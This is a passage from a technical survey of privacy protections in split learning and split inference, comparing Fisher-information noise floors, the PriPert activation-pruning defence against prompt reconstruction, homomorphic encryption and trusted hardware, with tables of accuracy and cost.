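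Real photographs have a far more informative prior, which has to be estimated from samples. If the estimate misses something the attacker knows, the calculated floor is too high. Maeng and colleagues therefore treat the floor as a guideline when they have to estimate the prior. The floor is also an average, like Xia and colleagues' bound, so it may not hold for an unusual image.

Hwang and colleagues found that the 2023 floor is often much too low, because it adds up the information in all directions before dividing. Suppose the client shrinks the difference between the two pixels tenfold before adding noise of 0.1. The server still learns the sum well but little about the difference. The 2023 formula gives a floor of 0.0085. Hwang and colleagues work out the error in each direction and then average, which gives 0.030.

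Hwang and colleagues' method can also give a floor without noise, but only if the client discards the same directions for every image, as it does when it sends only the sum of the two pixels. A deep network may discard different directions for different images, and if the average over images leaves no direction out, the noise-free floor is zero. They also derive floors for LPIPS and similar measures.

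The loss in accuracy depends on where the network is cut. Maeng and colleagues (2022) set the noise on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 so that the floor on an unbiased attacker's reconstruction error was 1 or 10. They had scaled the pixels to a variance of 1, so guessing a blank image gives an error of about 1. To reduce the noise needed, they added a layer that makes the message smaller and a training penalty on activations that respond strongly to the input relative to their size.

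| Cut | Floor of 1, noise only | Floor of 1, with both additions | Floor of 10, noise only | Floor of 10, with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 10.3% | 24.3% | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| After block 4 | 58.8% | 92.0% | 17.8% | 86.9% |
| After block 6 | 93.1% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 90.2% |

Accuracy without protection was 93.1%. At the earliest cut, which would suit a weak device best, the protected model's accuracy is close to chance. These results are for split inference, where the server sees each image once. In training, the Fisher information from independent noisy messages adds up, so 100 passes with an unchanging client would make the noise term 100 times larger.

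### Noise that defeats a particular attack

Some noise defences reduce a model's performance only slightly because they add very little noise. Clipping and slight noise stopped EXACT, the attack on private features by Qiu and colleagues, and lowered the model's AUC by at most 0.01 on three datasets. Qiu and colleagues do not give an $\varepsilon$ for this noise, but the standard analysis puts it in the thousands for a single gradient, which gives no practical privacy guarantee.

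The same paper also tests randomly flipping labels, which gives a real privacy guarantee, but only for the label. Flipping a yes-or-no label with probability 0.1 gives $\varepsilon = \ln(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.2. This left AUC unchanged on the census data and lowered it from 0.66 to 0.62 on the advertising data. A client that flips each label once and keeps the result loses no more privacy on later passes over the data.

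In language models, random noise strong enough to hide the prompt tends to ruin the answers. Fan and colleagues added noise to the activations of Qwen3-0.6B and attacked them with ActInv, which searches for a prompt that gives the same activations. At their second-highest noise level, 94.5% of the tokens in the reconstructed prompts were correct. At the highest, only 3.6% were, but the model's answers were useless. A GPT-4o judge scored them 0.54 out of 4, compared with 3.16 at the lowest noise level.

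PriPert, a defence published in May 2026, chooses how to disturb the activations instead of doing so at random. The client uses the derivatives of its own layers to estimate how changes in the activations would affect a reconstructed prompt. It then keeps a chosen share of the activations and sets the rest to zero. Another version adds a small calibrated perturbation, but it protected prompts less well at similar answer quality.

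This table compares PriPert with simply zeroing the smallest activations, using general questions and Qwen3-0.6B.

| Share set to zero | Correct tokens, smallest removed | Correct tokens, PriPert | Answer score, smallest removed | Answer score, PriPert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.4% | 59.9% | 2.77 | 3.11 |
| 50% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 2.36 | 2.92 |
| 70% | 69.6% | 18.0% | 1.84 | 2.63 |

PriPert does better on both measures, but a server that recovers a third of the words correctly may still learn what a prompt is about. With half the activations removed, 49.4% of the reconstructed tokens were correct on medical questions, perhaps because rare medical terms are easier to identify. The defence also worked less well on Falcon3-1B, where removing half the activations left 58.5% of tokens correct on the general questions and lowered the answer score to 1.19. PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000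 tokens on a powerful graphics card, compared with about 1 second for the simpler defences, and would take longer on a phone.

Fan and colleagues prove that the reconstruction error is at least the size of the disturbance to the activations divided by the steepest slope of the client's layers, and they call this bound independent of the attacker's strategy. But the proof assumes that the attacker looks for an input that reproduces the disturbed activations. A server that knows the defence can instead compare only the activations that were not removed, as Lei and colleagues' adaptive attack did on pruned image features. Fan and colleagues argue that ActInv already does this because it uses cosine distance. However, cosine distance also depends on the length of the attacker's full activation vector, so minimising it still pushes the attacker's values for the removed activations towards zero.

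Another claim for PriPert is that a large enough reconstruction error makes the true token unrecoverable by nearest-neighbour search. This doesn't follow, because the direction of the error matters too. If two tokens sit at 0 and 1 on a line and the first token is reconstructed at −0.6, the error is more than half the distance between the tokens, yet the nearest token is still the right one. PriPert therefore belongs with the defences that have worked against the attacks tried so far.

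### Encrypting the activations

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The client keeps the key and decrypts the result. Because the server cannot read the activations, this protection does not depend on what they contain.

In *Split Without a Leak*, Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023) used homomorphic encryption to train a U-shaped network that classifies heartbeats. The server ran only one linear layer. A ReLU requires comparing a number with zero, which their encryption scheme cannot do directly, and approximating it may reduce accuracy. The client therefore did most of the computation that split learning is meant to move to the server.

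| Heartbeat data | Encrypted? | Accuracy | Time per pass | Traffic per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | No | 88.1% | 8.6 seconds | 0.033 GB |
| MIT-BIH | Yes | 83.5% | 2.3 hours | 240 GB |
| PTB-XL | No | 67.7% | 15.6 seconds | 0.32 GB |
| PTB-XL | Yes | 58.7% | 27.8 hours | 2,625 GB |

On MIT-BIH, that is about 18 megabytes of traffic for every heartbeat of 128 values. Larger batches were faster but less accurate. With 64 heartbeats per batch, a pass took 16 minutes and accuracy fell to 62.1%.

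Encryption also fails if another message from the client reveals the activations. In an earlier protocol by the same group, the client encrypted its activations but sent two gradients unencrypted, those for the server's outputs and weights. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and the gradient for one output is 0.5. The gradient for that output's weights is then (1.5, 0.5), which the server can divide by 0.5 to get (3, 1). For a small batch, the server solves a set of equations instead. Nguyen and colleagues built this attack and recovered activations that closely resembled the originals.

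In the improved protocol, the client sends only the gradient for the outputs, and the server computes the gradient for its weights in encrypted form. This may not close the leak. The server's weights become encrypted when it updates them, so it adds a fixed random amount to hide them, sends them to the client for decryption, and subtracts that amount when they come back. The server then has both its old and new weights unencrypted, and it can divide their difference by the learning rate to get the gradient that the protocol was meant to hide. Rounding errors in the encryption would blur the result, but how much is unclear.

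The output gradient also reveals the label, as in other U-shaped systems, because only the true class has a negative value.

Secure multi-party computation, another cryptographic approach, lets several parties compute a result together and learn nothing beyond it, but it usually requires heavy communication. Carlini and colleagues explain why a client can't get this guarantee if it sends one message the server can compute on and then leaves. The server could combine the message with new data of its own, train another model, and repeat this as often as it liked. Preventing this requires the client to take part in more than one round.

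### Protected hardware

A server can also run its part of the network inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's other software cannot read. The hardware encrypts the area's memory and signs a statement identifying the program running there, and the client checks the signature before it sends any data. The server can then compute on ordinary numbers and evaluate ReLUs directly, which avoids the main limits of homomorphic encryption.

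Amazon offers a version called Nitro Enclaves, and Fan and colleagues cite a 2024 description of running a language model on confidential data in one. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors have had a confidential mode since the H100, which helps because large networks run slowly on general-purpose processors.

With an enclave, the client has to trust the hardware's designer and the program inside the enclave instead of the server's operator. Amazon both designs the isolation for Nitro Enclaves and runs the machines, so this service offers less protection to a client worried about Amazon itself. An operator with physical access may also be able to attack the hardware, for instance by tapping the connection between processor and memory. Programs can leak information through their running time or pattern of memory use, even when nobody can read the memory.

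If the client accepts these risks, it could send the raw image to the protected program and would no longer need to split the network for privacy. Splitting could still reduce the client's traffic, or limit the damage if someone broke the hardware's protection.

### What each protection buys

| Protection | Guarantee | Server it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local differential privacy | No two inputs are easy to tell apart | Any server, if the client counts every message | At $\varepsilon = 1$, at most 23% accuracy on ten classes |
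| Noise set by Fisher information | A minimum average pixel error, if the prior is estimated correctly | One that knows the client's weights | For an unbiased floor of 1 on CIFAR-10, 1 point of accuracy at a middle cut and 69 at the earliest |
| PriPert | None against a server that adapts to it | One that runs the attacks tested | Weaker answers and about four times the client's processing time |
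| Homomorphic encryption | The server cannot read encrypted activations | One that follows the protocol, if other messages do not reveal them | On MIT-BIH, about 950 times the time, 7,300 times the traffic and 4.6 points of accuracy |
| Protected hardware | The operator cannot read the protected memory | One that cannot break the hardware | Trust in the hardware's designer |

Of these protections, only local differential privacy keeps its full guarantee when the server sends false gradients, because the client clips the activations and adds the noise after its layers have run. If the client uses Fisher information to set the noise, a malicious server can train the client's layers to respond more strongly to the pixels, so the client has to recalculate the noise from its current weights. Encryption prevents the server from reading the activations but not from returning wrong results, and Nguyen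 and colleagues assume that the server returns correct ones.
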